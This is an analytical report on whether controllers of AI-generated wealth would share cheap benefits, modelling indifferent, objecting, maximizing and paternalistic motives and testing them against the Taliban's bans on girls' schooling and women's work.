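# Ideological, punitive and paternalistic motives for withholding or conditioning cheap benefits

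## The claim that AI wealth makes sharing cheap

A cheap benefit greatly helps the people who receive it and costs its provider a very small share of the provider's resources. Governments, churches and rich individuals have often withheld such benefits, or attached conditions to them, because they thought the recipients undeserving, sinful or in need of improvement. Saving money had little to do with it. These motives would matter more if artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to do nearly all the work that people now do for wages. A small group could then end up with most of the world's income and no practical need for other people, and everyone else's standard of living would depend on what that group wanted.

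In this report, the controller is the person or group that decides who receives AI wealth, such as a head of state, a ruling party or the founders of an AI company. In historical cases, the controller is whoever commands the state's resources. A fair number of people who have thought about such a controller do not worry much about poverty. They expect output to grow enormously, while the cost of feeding, housing and curing eight billion people stays roughly the same or falls. That cost would become a tiny share of total output, so they think a controller with even slight goodwill would pay it.

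### How small the share becomes

The essayist L Rudolf L argues that states came to care about their citizens' freedom and education partly because they needed skilled workers and prosperous customers. AI that replaces human labour would remove that need, and today's owners may then stay on top permanently. But he does not expect material want to be the problem if AI is strong enough. In his example, the US government does nothing for foreigners, and American billionaires give 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, for that 1% to provide every person on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000.

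Giving eight billion people $500,000 each would take $4 quadrillion. If that is 1% of the billionaires' wealth, their total wealth is $400 quadrillion. Sixteen doublings earlier, it was about $6 trillion, close to what American billionaires owned when he wrote. He measures wealth by how much it can buy of the things people need, so a boom that only raises share prices does not count.

The claim depends heavily on the speed of growth. Sixteen doublings take about 375 years at 3% a year, but eight years if the economy doubles every six months. L Rudolf L has fast growth in mind, and acknowledges that even material comfort could be in doubt if growth is slower or if most people lose their power during the transition.

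The blogger Scott Alexander replied to him in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, allowing that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let even the poor live like kings. Alexander also described how this could happen without kindness. The world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, so each billionaire could rule a world of their own. Rulers who wanted subjects would have to compete for them, probably by offering better material conditions. This works only if the subjects can leave. In a later and more flippant piece, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he pointed out that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, and concluded that "your worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies."

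If many people hold the wealth, the claim requires only that a few of them be generous, perhaps giving away a millionth of what they own, and that the others not interfere.

*On owning galaxies* objects to the picture on different grounds, calling it a failure of imagination to suppose that property rights will survive the arrival of AI far more capable than humans. That may well be right, but the objection concerns who the controller will be and leaves open what the controller will want.

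### Herd's argument about a single ruler

When there is only one controller, anyone refused help has no other donor to turn to. Seth Herd, who writes on AI safety, considered this harder case in 2026. He imagines one person or a small group in secure control of an obedient superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

Such a ruler could help humanity by telling the AI, in about one sentence, to make life better for people, then choosing among the plans it offers. They would hardly notice the resources this used up, since, as Herd suggests, one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone. So the ruler does not have to be good by ordinary standards. If their empathy outweighs their sadism even slightly, so that they wish other people more good than ill, people get a very good life, because the ruler gives up almost nothing by helping them.

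Herd thinks the balance is positive in the vast majority of people, including most of those psychologists would class as psychopaths. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic toward most others, though he accepts that such people are more common among the powerful. He puts the chance of good to very good outcomes under one secure ruler at 90 to 99%, and thinks there is a substantial chance of a near-best outcome. The remaining 1 to 10% is mostly the risk that a truly horrible person gets control. His confidence rests partly on the claim that secure power improves rulers over time.

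He says he has spent limited time on the question and found almost no other close analysis of it. He would rather nobody built such a system until people understand it better.

Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom in its last period. He thinks the nobles were selfish and only rarely cruel for cruelty's sake. Freeing their serfs would have impoverished them, and some of the worst abuses came from landowners who faced ruin and squeezed their serfs to stay afloat. Lighter taxes and less forced labour would have cost the nobles fairly little, but still more than they were willing to give up for the serfs. Herd sees their concern for others as small but above zero, so on his account the same nobles would have been kind if kindness had cost them nothing.

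This evidence is weak. Herd says everything he knows about the period comes from asking two AI models, and the case could not settle the matter even if he had every detail right. A landowner who cares slightly about his serfs, one who cares nothing for them, and one who believes God made them to labour will all behave in much the same way as long as exploiting them is profitable. Telling these landowners apart requires cases in which withholding made no money or lost it.

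### What the claim assumes about motives

People who claim that AI wealth makes sharing cheap assume, usually without saying so, an indifferent controller, who cares mainly about themselves and neither wishes others harm nor minds what they have. If this controller is even slightly kind, they will share once the cost falls far enough. But some controllers have an objecting motive, which means they count some people's having a benefit as bad in itself, whatever it costs. Making the benefit nearly free doesn't give them a reason to share it, because they weren't withholding it over the expense.

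Althaus, who studies the dangers of fanatical and malevolent people, is fairly hopeful about ordinary selfishness. He thinks most people value animal welfare somewhat, but not enough to give up meat, and that technology should let them spare animals while giving up much less. Selfish people can also bargain. An altruist could pay them to use a slightly less efficient method that causes far less suffering, and both would benefit. It is much harder to strike such a bargain with a sadist, or with a fanatic who believes that wrongdoers ought to suffer, because the suffering is what they want. Althaus has also suggested that abundance may make such differences more prominent, because people who have plenty of everything and don't need jobs have less reason to argue about how to create wealth and more reason to argue about what it is for.

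Some optimists acknowledge the exception but think it is rare. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka considers what a ruler like Putin would want if he didn't need to hold on to power and could learn and reflect as much as he liked (his "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV). Habryka expects a world full of flourishing people. He makes an exception for minds with a "fanatical dedication to a belief system or vision", but argues that they rarely hold power because the competition for it weeds out broken minds. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are evidence against that last claim. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) observes that all three were probably fanatics years before they took power, and were remarkably good at taking it. They reasoned practically about power while staying dogmatic about nearly everything else.

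Herd defines a good outcome as one that the people living in it, and many of today's most thoughtful people, would approve of. He makes an exception for people with strong religious commitments or idiosyncratic philosophies, who might recoil from it in horror. This seems a fair definition of "good", but the controller could be one of the people who would recoil.

A ruler's kindness doesn't remove the problem either. In the published debate that led to Herd's essay, his opponent asked what happens if the ruler is a do-gooder whose views come from religion or ideology. Such a ruler might impose conversion therapy on gay people or try to create a New Soviet Man, with real concern for everyone involved. This person is hard to place on a single scale from sadism to empathy. Herd himself lists among the risks a ruler who is not especially bad but wants something strange and never changes their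 mind.

### The motives that break it

The clearest case is a controller who believes that God's law or the moral order forbids certain people from having certain things. For example, a ruler who thinks that only God may set the length of a life might withhold a treatment that triples the human lifespan, even if it cost no more than an aspirin. Althaus and his co-authors call preferences "fussy" if they condemn almost every possible arrangement of the world, including arrangements full of happy people.

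A utopian controller wants to create a new kind of society and usually a new kind of person to live in it. Such a controller sees comforts that tie people to their old lives as obstacles, even when the new society is supposed to be rich.

Someone with a punitive motive wants people to go without because they think those people deserve it. In practice, this motive overlaps with group hostility, where people are hostile to another group without naming any offence.

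Paternalism is a gentler motive, the wish to make recipients live in the way the controller thinks is good for them. A paternalistic controller wants people to be well off and is happy to pay for it, but attaches conditions.

A controller who wants to maximize something can withhold wealth without ill will toward anyone. Preferences are satiable when a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully, and insatiable when more resources are always better. Someone who wants a comfortable life soon runs out of things to buy, but someone who wants to maximize computing power, scientific knowledge or the number of happy minds always has another use for the money. They may come to see whatever other people consume as a loss to the cause, even if they don't object to anyone's comfort.

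Finally, successionism is the view that the future should, or may rightly, belong mainly to AI instead of humanity. A controller who holds it may think that resources given to humans go to the wrong beings. Herd's opponent raised the related worry that even a ruler who isn't a successionist has no particular reason to choose humans, because a ruler with resources to spare for their favourite creatures can design new ones.

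These motives can occur in any combination, and they vary widely in intensity from person to person. Althaus and his co-authors define ideological fanaticism as a combination of dogmatic certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a readiness to use any means. The term describes how people hold a belief more than which belief they hold, and Althaus and his co-authors treat fanaticism as a matter of degree.

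### Refusing, forbidding and attaching conditions

A controller can keep people from a benefit in several ways, which writers on AI wealth tend to conflate. A controller of the lifespan treatment could refuse to supply it, or could forbid anyone to make it, buy it or accept it from somebody else. The controller could also make provision conditional, supplying the treatment only to people who behave in certain ways, hold certain beliefs or belong to certain groups.

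Refusal alone is weak evidence of motive, because a controller with neither goodwill nor ill will would also refuse, out of indifference. Refusal also leaves room for others to provide the benefit, such as a charity, a neighbouring state or the recipients themselves, and Amodei's pledge is meant to fill that gap.

Forbidding a benefit stops people from getting it elsewhere. It also takes effort, since someone has to watch the borders and punish smugglers. A controller who doesn't care whether people have the benefit has no reason to do this unless they fear what people would do with it. So when a government bans something cheap and harmless that others are ready to supply, it is much more likely that the government objects to people having it. The distinction between refusing and forbidding weakens as control becomes more complete. If one group owns all the land, energy and machines, people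 can't provide for themselves, and a refusal has the same effect as a ban.

Motives are hardest to infer when provision is conditional. Most people may well receive the benefit, and the controller may look generous, or even be generous. The same rule can serve a paternalist who wants to improve people, a cynic who wants obedience, or a zealot who wants unbelievers to feel worse off. It helps to ask whether the people left out could choose to meet the condition. They could attend a class or swear an oath, even if doing so violated their conscience. But a condition based on parentage amounts to a refusal for those it excludes, because they can't change who their parents were.

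## How different motives respond when giving becomes cheaper

This report uses a small model of its own to illustrate how much each kind of controller's behavior changes as wealth grows. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a controller has W trillion dollars a year and values spending it on themselves at ln W, the natural logarithm of W. Every doubling of W then adds the same value, about 0.69, so an extra trillion matters much less to a rich controller than to a poor one. The benefit is $10,000 a year for each of eight billion people, or $80 trillion in all. The world now produces somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so W = 100 describes a controller who owns nearly all of today's output, and W = 10,000 describes the same controller after output has grown a hundredfold.

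### Indifferent and objecting controllers

Giving leaves the controller with W − 80, a loss of ln(W/(W − 80)). An indifferent controller gives if their goodwill is larger than this loss. Suppose their goodwill is 0.01, which means they would give up about 1% of their resources for everyone to have the benefit.

The loss from giving falls from 1.61 at W = 100, where the controller refuses, to 0.008 at W = 10,000, where the controller gives. The controller starts giving at about W = 8,040. Someone with a tenth as much goodwill would have to be about ten times as rich before giving. This illustrates Herd's argument that any goodwill above zero is enough once the controller is sufficiently rich.

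If the controller also has an objecting motive, a dislike of 0.02 for people having the benefit, goodwill and dislike together come to −0.01. The controller then refuses at any level of wealth, and would refuse even if the benefit were free. A dislike smaller than the goodwill would only delay giving. With a dislike of 0.005, for example, the controller gives once W passes about 16,000.

If people could get the benefit without the controller's help, a controller who objected to it would pay up to about 1% of W to stop them. That is $1 trillion a year at W = 100 and $100 trillion at W = 10,000, which is more than the benefit itself would have cost. Growth therefore makes this controller more dangerous. If policing a ban costs $5 trillion a year, the poorer controller leaves people alone, while the richer one imposes the ban.

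*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly warns that advanced AI could make punishment possible on an enormous scale at relatively small cost. It also argues that as technology matures, outcomes will depend less on accidents and natural processes and more on what powerful agents want for its own sake.

### Controllers who maximize something

A controller who wants as much computing power as possible might value resources at W, so that each extra unit is worth the same to them however rich they get. Some moral theories are insatiable in the same way. By giving, this controller loses 80 units of value whether W is 100 or 10,000. If their goodwill is worth $1 trillion to them, no amount of growth will make them share.

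A lower price could lead a controller who now withholds the benefit to provide it. If machines could feed, house and cure everyone for $100 a head, the bill would be $0.8 trillion and the controller would pay it. But this works only if providing the benefit takes less of whatever the controller is maximizing. Robots may make bread very cheap in dollars, but if solar panels and computers could stand where the wheat grows, every acre of wheat still leaves the controller one less acre for computers.

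### Controllers who attach conditions

Monitoring how everyone lives also costs $0.8 trillion a year at $100 per person, or 1% of the cost of the benefit. A condition that excludes more than 1% of people therefore pays for itself, and a controller short of money might impose one just to save money. At W = 10,000, monitoring costs the controller less than 0.0001 on the logarithmic scale, and the savings from excluding a few people are also tiny. A controller that rich who still attaches conditions probably cares how people live or wants something from them, such as obedience.

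Suppose a paternalist puts a value of 0.01 on people having the benefit and living in the approved way, but only 0.004 on their having it and living as they please, and that everyone would comply with the conditions. At W = 10,000 this controller gives with conditions and would refuse without them, so the conditions help people get the benefit sooner. At W = 100,000 the controller would give even if conditions were impossible, but still attaches them when possible because wealth has made monitoring cheaper along with everything else.

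Economists draw a related distinction between non-paternalistic altruists, who want other people to have more of whatever those people want, and paternalistic altruists, who have views about what others should consume. Archibald and Donaldson (1976) examined the non-paternalistic kind in *Non-Paternalism and the Basic Theorems of Welfare Economics*. Dziewulski and Wozny (2026) treat the difference as a matter of degree. For them, one parent is more altruistic than another if their aims follow the child's preferences more closely, and a wholly paternalistic parent keeps to their own preferences whatever the child wants. By this standard, a controller who spends a lot of money on people could still be barely altruistic.

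### Preferences about other people's lives

The model's goodwill and dislike are crude versions of preferences economists have long studied. The encyclopedia entry *Preferences, Interdependent* gives a general formula that adds people's satisfaction from their own consumption to a weighted term for somebody else's. The weight runs from −1 to 1, and zero is pure self-interest. *Concepts of Extended Preference* uses both preferences and prices to define concepts such as benevolence, destructiveness and begrudging others a transfer.

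The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of something, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses his example of a law school that excludes black students. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his chances, or because he despises black people and dislikes the races mixing. If the school had room for everyone, only the second reason would remain.

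Dworkin thought that utilitarians, who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences overall, should ignore external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. Otherwise a person's prospects would depend on how much others respect or like them. But this rule also excludes preferences that come from kindness. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, the lawyer Michael Winger objected that the case for welfare programmes or any form of charity must rest on external preferences. People living under a single controller are already in the position that worried Dworkin, and excluding external preferences wouldn't free them from it, because the controller's goodwill is all they have to rely on.

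The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (Harsanyi, 1977), he leaves sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of his measure of social good, because goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. He had already replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He still excluded hostile preferences explicitly because he accepted that they might remain even then. This counts against Habryka's assumption that more knowledge and reflection would lead most rulers to want a flourishing world.

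A controller can also ignore Harsanyi's rule. The philosopher R. M. Hare, defending utilitarianism, argued that no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering involved. Chang replies that with enough Nazis and few enough victims, the Nazis' combined desire would outweigh it. A single controller doesn't have to make this comparison, and will act on their dislike if it outweighs their goodwill, however much the victims lose.

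Preferences of this kind cause problems even when nothing is scarce. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, thinks that society should let you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people are "nosey enough" to care which. His best-known example is about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. In the version on the economics website Econlib, Mr Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and failing that would like to read it himself.

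If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so respecting their liberty violates the Pareto principle (that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers).

The price of the book plays no part in this example. Prude would read a book he finds disgusting to keep Lewd from reading it, much as the objecting controller would pay for a ban. Chang proposes letting people trade away their rights, so that Lewd could agree not to read the book if Prude reads it. But Prude has to offer Lewd something only because Lewd has a right to read the book, and a controller with complete power over Lewd could take it without offering anything in return.

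In his encyclopedia article *Discrimination, Economic*, the economist Gary Becker measures the strength of employers' prejudice, which he calls "tastes for discrimination", by how much income they will forfeit to avoid hiring members of a group. When a minority's wages fall below what its members produce, an employer who won't hire them gives up profit. If a trade union or a minimum wage law keeps their wages from falling, refusing to hire them costs nothing, and Becker expects employers to discriminate more.

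Becker's measure needs adjusting when people differ greatly in wealth. The objecting controller will spend a hundred times as much on a ban at W = 10,000 as at W = 100, even though the dislike is the same. The share of resources someone gives up is a better guide to how strongly they feel.

### Sacred values

Some people would refuse to put any number on their objection. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members may not compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. Faith in God, racial equality and the freedom of the individual can all be sacred values. People who name a price for their children have failed as parents, even if nobody pays it. In two experiments, people responded with moral outrage to trades that put a money value on sacred things.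 They also acted to reaffirm their own values, which the researchers call moral cleansing.

The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* says sacred values are powerful because they remove the need to make trade-offs, the hardest part of any decision. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that bargaining over a sacred value with rational offers can easily backfire.

In the model, a sacred objection would be an infinite dislike, which no goodwill could outweigh. Taken literally, this would mean that the controller spends almost everything they own on enforcing the ban, which hardly anyone does. Tetlock and colleagues caution that people's choices may not match what they say. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a trade that violates a sacred value once somebody describes it as routine or as a tragic choice. A ruler who believes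 that only God may set the length of a life might refuse any payment for allowing the lifespan treatment, yet allow it if the clergy called it ordinary medicine. Making the treatment cheaper would not bring about this change.

Sacred values don't always lead people to forbid things. A controller might believe they must never supply the treatment themselves but not want to stop others from doing so. A controller who regards feeding the hungry as a sacred duty might give away the $80 trillion even at W = 100.

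### What the model leaves out

The model adds motives together as fixed amounts, but real people's motives are mixed and changeable. *Preferences, Interdependent* allows the weight a person gives to someone else's consumption to vary with their own consumption. For a rich controller, the loss from giving is roughly 80/W. If goodwill also shrinks in proportion to 1/W, perhaps because very rich people lose touch with everyone else, then growth never closes the gap between goodwill and that loss.

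Goodwill also varies with the recipient. Providing for 80 million people costs $0.8 trillion, so a controller with goodwill of 0.01 toward a favoured nation of that size would provide for it even at W = 100. If their goodwill toward an equally large nation is only 0.001, they would not provide for it until W reached about 800. Favouritism without ill will therefore becomes less harmful as wealth grows. But a nation the controller dislikes on balance gets nothing at any level of wealth.

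Several controllers may behave very differently from one. Becker points out that even strong average prejudice among employers can do little damage to a small minority, because a few unprejudiced employers can hire all of its members. A larger group would have to look for work with prejudiced employers too, and eight billion people are a very large group. If ten controllers have $1,000 trillion each, one of them giving alone would need goodwill of about 0.083, ten times what a single owner of $10,000 trillion would need. If all ten share the cost equally, each needs only 0.008, the same as the single owner. Generous controllers can do little, however, if the others can forbid the gift. Becker notes that people in several countries have persuaded their governments to protect them from "unfair" competition by minorities.

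### Testing for an objection

At W = 100, the indifferent controller, the objector and the maximizer all refuse to give, and every historical ruler was poorer than that. As with the Russian landowners, they differ in how they act when giving would cost nothing, perhaps because a charity offers to pay, or when withholding costs money through guards, lost taxes or forgone foreign aid.

A ruler with even slight goodwill gives when giving is free. An indifferent ruler might not bother, but will stop withholding once withholding becomes expensive, and so will a maximizer. A ruler who keeps withholding at a loss and gains nothing else from it probably objects to people having the benefit. The same reasoning applies to a condition that costs more to enforce than it saves.

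The difficulty is showing that the ruler gains nothing else by withholding the benefit. Withholding may protect a ruler from revolt or give them something to bargain with. A ruler with plenty of goodwill may also ban a vaccine because they sincerely believe it is poison. Anyone applying the test therefore has to consider what the ruler believed at the time. A single refusal is weaker evidence than one that continues for years while the losses grow.

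A ruler who lifts a ban may still object to what it prohibited. At W = 100, the objecting controller drops the ban if it costs more than $1 trillion a year, but at W = 10,000 they would pay nearly a hundred times as much to keep it. Similarly, a poor government that lifts a ban in return for foreign aid may dislike what it now permits as much as before, and might have kept the ban if it had been rich enough to do without the aid.

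## The Taliban's bans on girls' schooling and women's work

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that governs Afghanistan, have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021. Saving money can't be the reason, because UN agencies and charities are eager to teach these girls, and the ban makes a very poor country poorer. The government also forbids others to teach them. The bans pass the test for an objecting motive if the Taliban lose something by them and gain nothing in return, but both conditions are harder to establish than they seem.

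### Five years of bans

The Taliban took power in August 2021, as American and NATO troops left. The next month they barred girls from formal schooling beyond grade six, the last year of primary school, according to UNICEF Ireland's *2.6 million girls in Afghanistan denied secondary education since 2021* (2026). Officials then spent months promising Afghans and foreign diplomats that the schools would reopen in March 2022. On 23 March, just before the girls were due back, the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, extended the ban indefinitely. Ahmed and Dadlani (2025) describe this in *Girls' Education and Divisions within the Afghan Taliban* as Akhundzada overruling his own council.

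In December 2022 the government closed the universities to women, when more than 100,000 were studying there, and barred Afghan women from working for aid organisations. It later closed the medical institutes to women too. The news site KabulNow (2026) reports that women may no longer teach boys, which has left some boys with unqualified teachers and others with none. A morality law of August 2024 formalised the existing restrictions and added new ones.

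The bans were still in place in late 2026. No women enrolled at a university that year, according to Ariana News' *UNESCO warns Afghanistan risks losing an entire generation of professionals* (2026). Women can't go to parks or gyms or work in most jobs. Educated women can still work fairly freely in teaching, health care and law enforcement, but according to UNICEF's *The Costs of Inaction on Girls' Education and Women's Labour Force Participation* (2026), they can't hold managerial posts or deal with male colleagues.

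### What the chief justice's book says

*The Islamic Emirate and its System of Governance*, a 302-page book in Arabic by the Taliban's chief justice, Abdul Hakim Haqqani, with a foreword by Hibatullah, is the fullest account of what the Taliban think a state is for. Butt (2023) reviewed it in *A Taleban Theory of State* for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation. Butt is a journalist and a graduate of Deoband, the Indian seminary the Taliban are thought to look up to, so he argues with Haqqani from inside the same tradition.

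Haqqani wants a "government of guidance" that has people live under God's law, which he contrasts with a government devoted to accumulating wealth. This is paternalism on a very large scale, and an estimate of lost economic output is unlikely to change the mind of a ruler who believes in it. In another chapter, he insists that the Emirate will never give in to outside pressure. Haqqani apparently wrote this in exile in Pakistan before 2021, when he controlled no schools and had nothing to bargain with.

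He accepts modern education only within a religious framework. He thinks immersion in the modern sciences is "lethal" to people's faith, and he blames it for what he calls the previous government's atheism. In his view, religious study leads people to know God, while modern study brings only worldly and passing benefits.

Haqqani holds that women must learn about whatever they are required to do, so they must study their religion because they must practise it. He quotes a medieval jurist who held that a wife may leave home to study without her husband's permission if he will neither teach her nor let her go. But Haqqani also thinks women should leave the house only in urgent need, and he never says whether learning mathematics or biology counts as one. He spends the rest of the chapter on how women should dress and behave if they have to go out. Butt reads the book as making a ban easy to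 accept without quite arguing for one.

Butt thinks Haqqani's own rule could justify reopening the schools. The Taliban agree that women should work in health care, and nobody can become a midwife or a doctor on religious education alone. He also does not find Haqqani's hostility to science in the Deoband tradition. In 1869 the seminary shortened its course from ten years to six, partly so that graduates would have time to study modern sciences. Butt suspects the hostility is particularly Afghan, because governments there have tended to introduce modern learning as part of a secular programme.

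### From doctrine to decree

Haqqani leaves the question of girls' schools open in his book, so someone else had to decide it. He favours a constitution, an independent judiciary and a consultative assembly, but does not say whether the assembly can bind the ruler. In practice, according to Butt, Hibatullah is the chief executive, the source of all legislation and the final judge.

Enforcement also has a basis in doctrine. Islamic tradition recognises three ways of forbidding evil: by force, by speech and in one's heart. Butt says scholars have generally left force to rulers and limited themselves to admonition. Taliban scholars now use both force and admonition. Naharnet's *Afghan women defy Taliban bans by opening secret schools, running small businesses* (2026) reports that the Taliban's morality police patrol the streets and can detain women who break the rules, and that some women have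 been beaten.

The exemptions help show what the leadership objects to. Girls' madrasas (religious schools) have stayed open, and Butt reports that dozens of minibuses were available to take girls to one in Kandahar. So the leadership can't simply object to teenage girls leaving the house, or to the expense of teaching them. Girls may also attend language courses, and those up to age 15 who missed primary school can catch up at special centres. These centres had 85,000 girls in 2024, according to UNICEF USA's *By Restricting Girls' Education, Afghanistan Faces Future With Fewer Teachers, Health Workers*. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, runs literacy classes in private homes with the authorities' knowledge. Girls' enrolment in primary school rose from 74% to 87% between 2022 and 2024, by UNICEF's measure.

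The Taliban still bar girls past the age of about 12 from the ordinary modern curriculum. Haqqani's fear of science can't explain this alone. If science endangers faith, it should endanger boys' faith too, yet they still go to secondary school. The ban makes sense only alongside his view that women belong at home and don't need worldly knowledge enough to justify the risk.

Some girls get around the ban on schooling. *Beyond the Ban* (2026), an Afghanistan Analysts Network report, describes a teenager who takes grade 11 online six days a week. Secret schools were more common in the first years of the ban, but as the Taliban tightened their control, some closed and others moved online. Nobody counts how many girls still study this way. Online classes require a phone and an internet connection, which many families can't afford. UNICEF USA describes a 14-year-old whose mother cleans a hospital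 at night and a school by day but still can't buy her a phone.

### How many girls

UN agencies have published at least four figures for the girls out of school, and news reports often confuse them.

UNICEF estimates that 3.8 million girls aged 7 to 18 were not attending school in 2024, whatever the reason. About 3 million girls of that age were already out of school in 2019, under the previous government, so the headline of Massoud (2026), *Taliban school ban leaves nearly 3.8 million Afghan girls out of education*, greatly overstates the ban's effect. UNICEF's figure of 2.6 million covers only out-of-school girls aged 13 to 18, including those who never finished primary school. UNICEF has since described the same number as girls denied secondary education over five years, which is not how its study defined it. UNESCO's estimate of 2.4 million covers girls shut out of secondary school in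 2026.

UNICEF's figure of 1 million comes closest to isolating the effect of the ban. In 2019 about 90% of girls who finished grade six went on to grade seven. Roughly 275,000 girls a year have been in grade six since, so at that rate about 250,000 a year, or a million over four years, would have gone on. But this leaves out the girls who were already in secondary school when the Taliban arrived. ABC News' *2.4 million Afghan girls shut out of secondary school* (2026) cites a UNESCO estimate of nearly a million such girls. The number of girls whose schooling the ban cut short is therefore probably closer to two million.

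### What the bans cost Afghanistan

UNICEF estimates that the restrictions cost at least $84 million a year in lost output, about 0.5% of Afghanistan's GDP in 2023. UNICEF started with a 2020 survey in which women's monthly income averaged 6,708 afghanis, from about 5,450 for those with no education to 9,570 for those who had studied beyond secondary school. Only 16.5% of women were in the labour force, so the average across all women of working age was 1,107 afghanis a month.

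UNICEF then models a future in which every working woman who would have gone beyond primary school has stopped there, and earns what women with a primary education earn now. Average monthly earnings per woman of working age fall by 88 afghanis to 1,019, a loss of $168 million a year across 10 million women. UNICEF assumes that men could do half of the lost work, which reduces the loss to $84 million.

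The arithmetic seems to contain an error. UNICEF says it keeps women's share of the labour force at 16.5%, but the figure of 1,019 results only if the share drops to 16%. At 16.5%, the loss is about 56 afghanis a month instead of 88, and the annual total is roughly $53 million, or 0.3% of GDP.

The estimated cost of $84 million a year applies to the long run, when no working woman has more than a primary education, but UNICEF's press release, *Restrictions on girls' education and women's employment in Afghanistan* (2026), presents it as a current cost. The estimate leaves out the women whom the government has already forced from their jobs. The calculation also gives a lasting difference in the level of output, not in its growth rate, so it doesn't support UNICEF's suggestion that lifting the bans would add half a percentage point to growth every year.

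Other methods give much larger numbers. *Depriving Girls Of Secondary Education Translates To A Loss* (UNICEF USA, 2022) reports UNICEF's estimate that keeping girls out of secondary school costs $500 million over 12 months, or 2.5% of GDP. The estimate relied on an earlier World Bank study of how much more workers earn with more education. UNESCO estimates that the university ban alone may cost $9.6 billion by 2066. Keeping girls out of school surely loses money, but these estimates don't establish how much, even to within a factor of five.

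Most of the loss also falls on people other than the rulers. The government collects about 15.5% of GDP in revenue, so an $84 million fall in output would reduce its revenue by about $13 million a year. Even a poor government can afford that for a policy it cares about.

The loss of trained women may hurt the Taliban more, because it undermines their own rules. They require women to treat female patients but have stopped training women to do it. UNICEF expects Afghanistan to lose up to 20,000 women teachers and 5,400 women health workers by 2030 through retirement and emigration, about a quarter of the 2021 workforce. The number of women teaching in basic education had already fallen from 72,963 in 2022 to 66,208 in 2024. If the Taliban were merely indifferent to women's education and wanted segregated hospitals to function, they would at least have kept the medical institutes open to women.

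### Aid and recognition

The Taliban stood to gain more from foreign money than from tax revenue. Donors cut off billions of dollars right after the takeover, before the Taliban had closed any schools, so the ban did not cause that loss. But by early 2022 Western donors had made girls' return to school a firm condition for better relations. Hibatullah extended the ban even though the Taliban's foreign minister was due to address a diplomatic forum in Qatar the day after the schools should have reopened, and rich countries were to meet the following week to pledge aid.

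It is hard to say how much he gave up. Donors still pay for humanitarian aid and basic services but have ended most development projects. In 2025 the UN asked for $2.42 billion for Afghanistan and received $989 million. UNICEF doesn't blame the bans for that shortfall, and aid might have been scarce without them. But even $100 million a year in renewed development projects would be worth more than seven times the revenue that UNICEF estimates was lost, so reopening the schools would very likely have brought a net financial gain.

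The diplomatic penalty for the bans has been shrinking. Only Russia recognises the Taliban government, as Tabla's *UNESCO Says 2.4 million Afghan Girls Denied Access to Secondary Education* (2026) notes. But Ahmed and Dadlani point out that China has sent an ambassador, India has accepted a Taliban envoy as acting consul, and the Taliban say the United States has lifted its bounties on three senior figures in one of the movement's factions. Hibatullah could reasonably conclude that foreign governments will accept his government if he waits.

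### Why the Taliban keep the bans

Rural custom alone does not seem to explain the bans, though some people attribute them to it. Custom and poverty no doubt help explain why so many girls were out of school before 2021, but 90% of the girls who finished primary school went on, so families who had sent their daughters that far usually wanted them to continue. Arab News' *Torment of Afghan fathers as daughters deprived of education* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP interviewed fathers across the country and found even deeply religious men questioning the ban, though fathers willing to talk to reporters may not be typical. Even so, a government that only wanted to respect custom could let fathers decide, and it would not need morality police to stop the ones who disagree with it.

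There is little sign that the Taliban are using the bans as a bargaining chip for aid or recognition. They let the best moment for a trade pass in March 2022, then closed the universities and the medical institutes. In five years they have not said what they would accept in exchange for lifting the bans, and they have told even Islamic countries that girls' education is a domestic matter. Foreign pressure may have made reopening less likely, because any reopening would now look like the surrender that Haqqani's book rules out.

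Another possibility is that Hibatullah fears losing the fighters who won the war, many of whom expected a stricter state than the one they got. This is somewhat plausible, since the movement has long worried more about discontent among its hardliners than among its moderates. But most of the leadership reportedly wanted the girls back in school, including the interior and defence ministers, who have more reason than most to know what the fighters will tolerate.

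That disagreement makes it more plausible that the leader was asserting his own power. Before March 2022, many observers took Hibatullah for a weak figure who deferred to others. By overruling his ministers on the most watched decision of the year, he showed his authority over them and pleased senior clerics who felt that the government in Kabul was ignoring them. This motive accounts well for the timing and the humiliating way he did it, but less well for the choice of girls' schooling. He could have asserted himself on an issue that did his government less damage, and once he had won, he had little need to extend the ban to universities and medical training. Still, every new ban is also a new demand for obedience, and backing down now would embarrass him, so the wish for control may well help keep the bans in place.

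Sincere belief fits the widest range of facts. It explains why religious schools are exempt, why the government gave up its own supply of midwives, and why neither money nor appeals from other Muslim countries have ended the bans. Hibatullah probably thinks a modern education is wrong for teenage girls, and he probably also thinks he is protecting them, which would make his motive both ideological and paternalistic.

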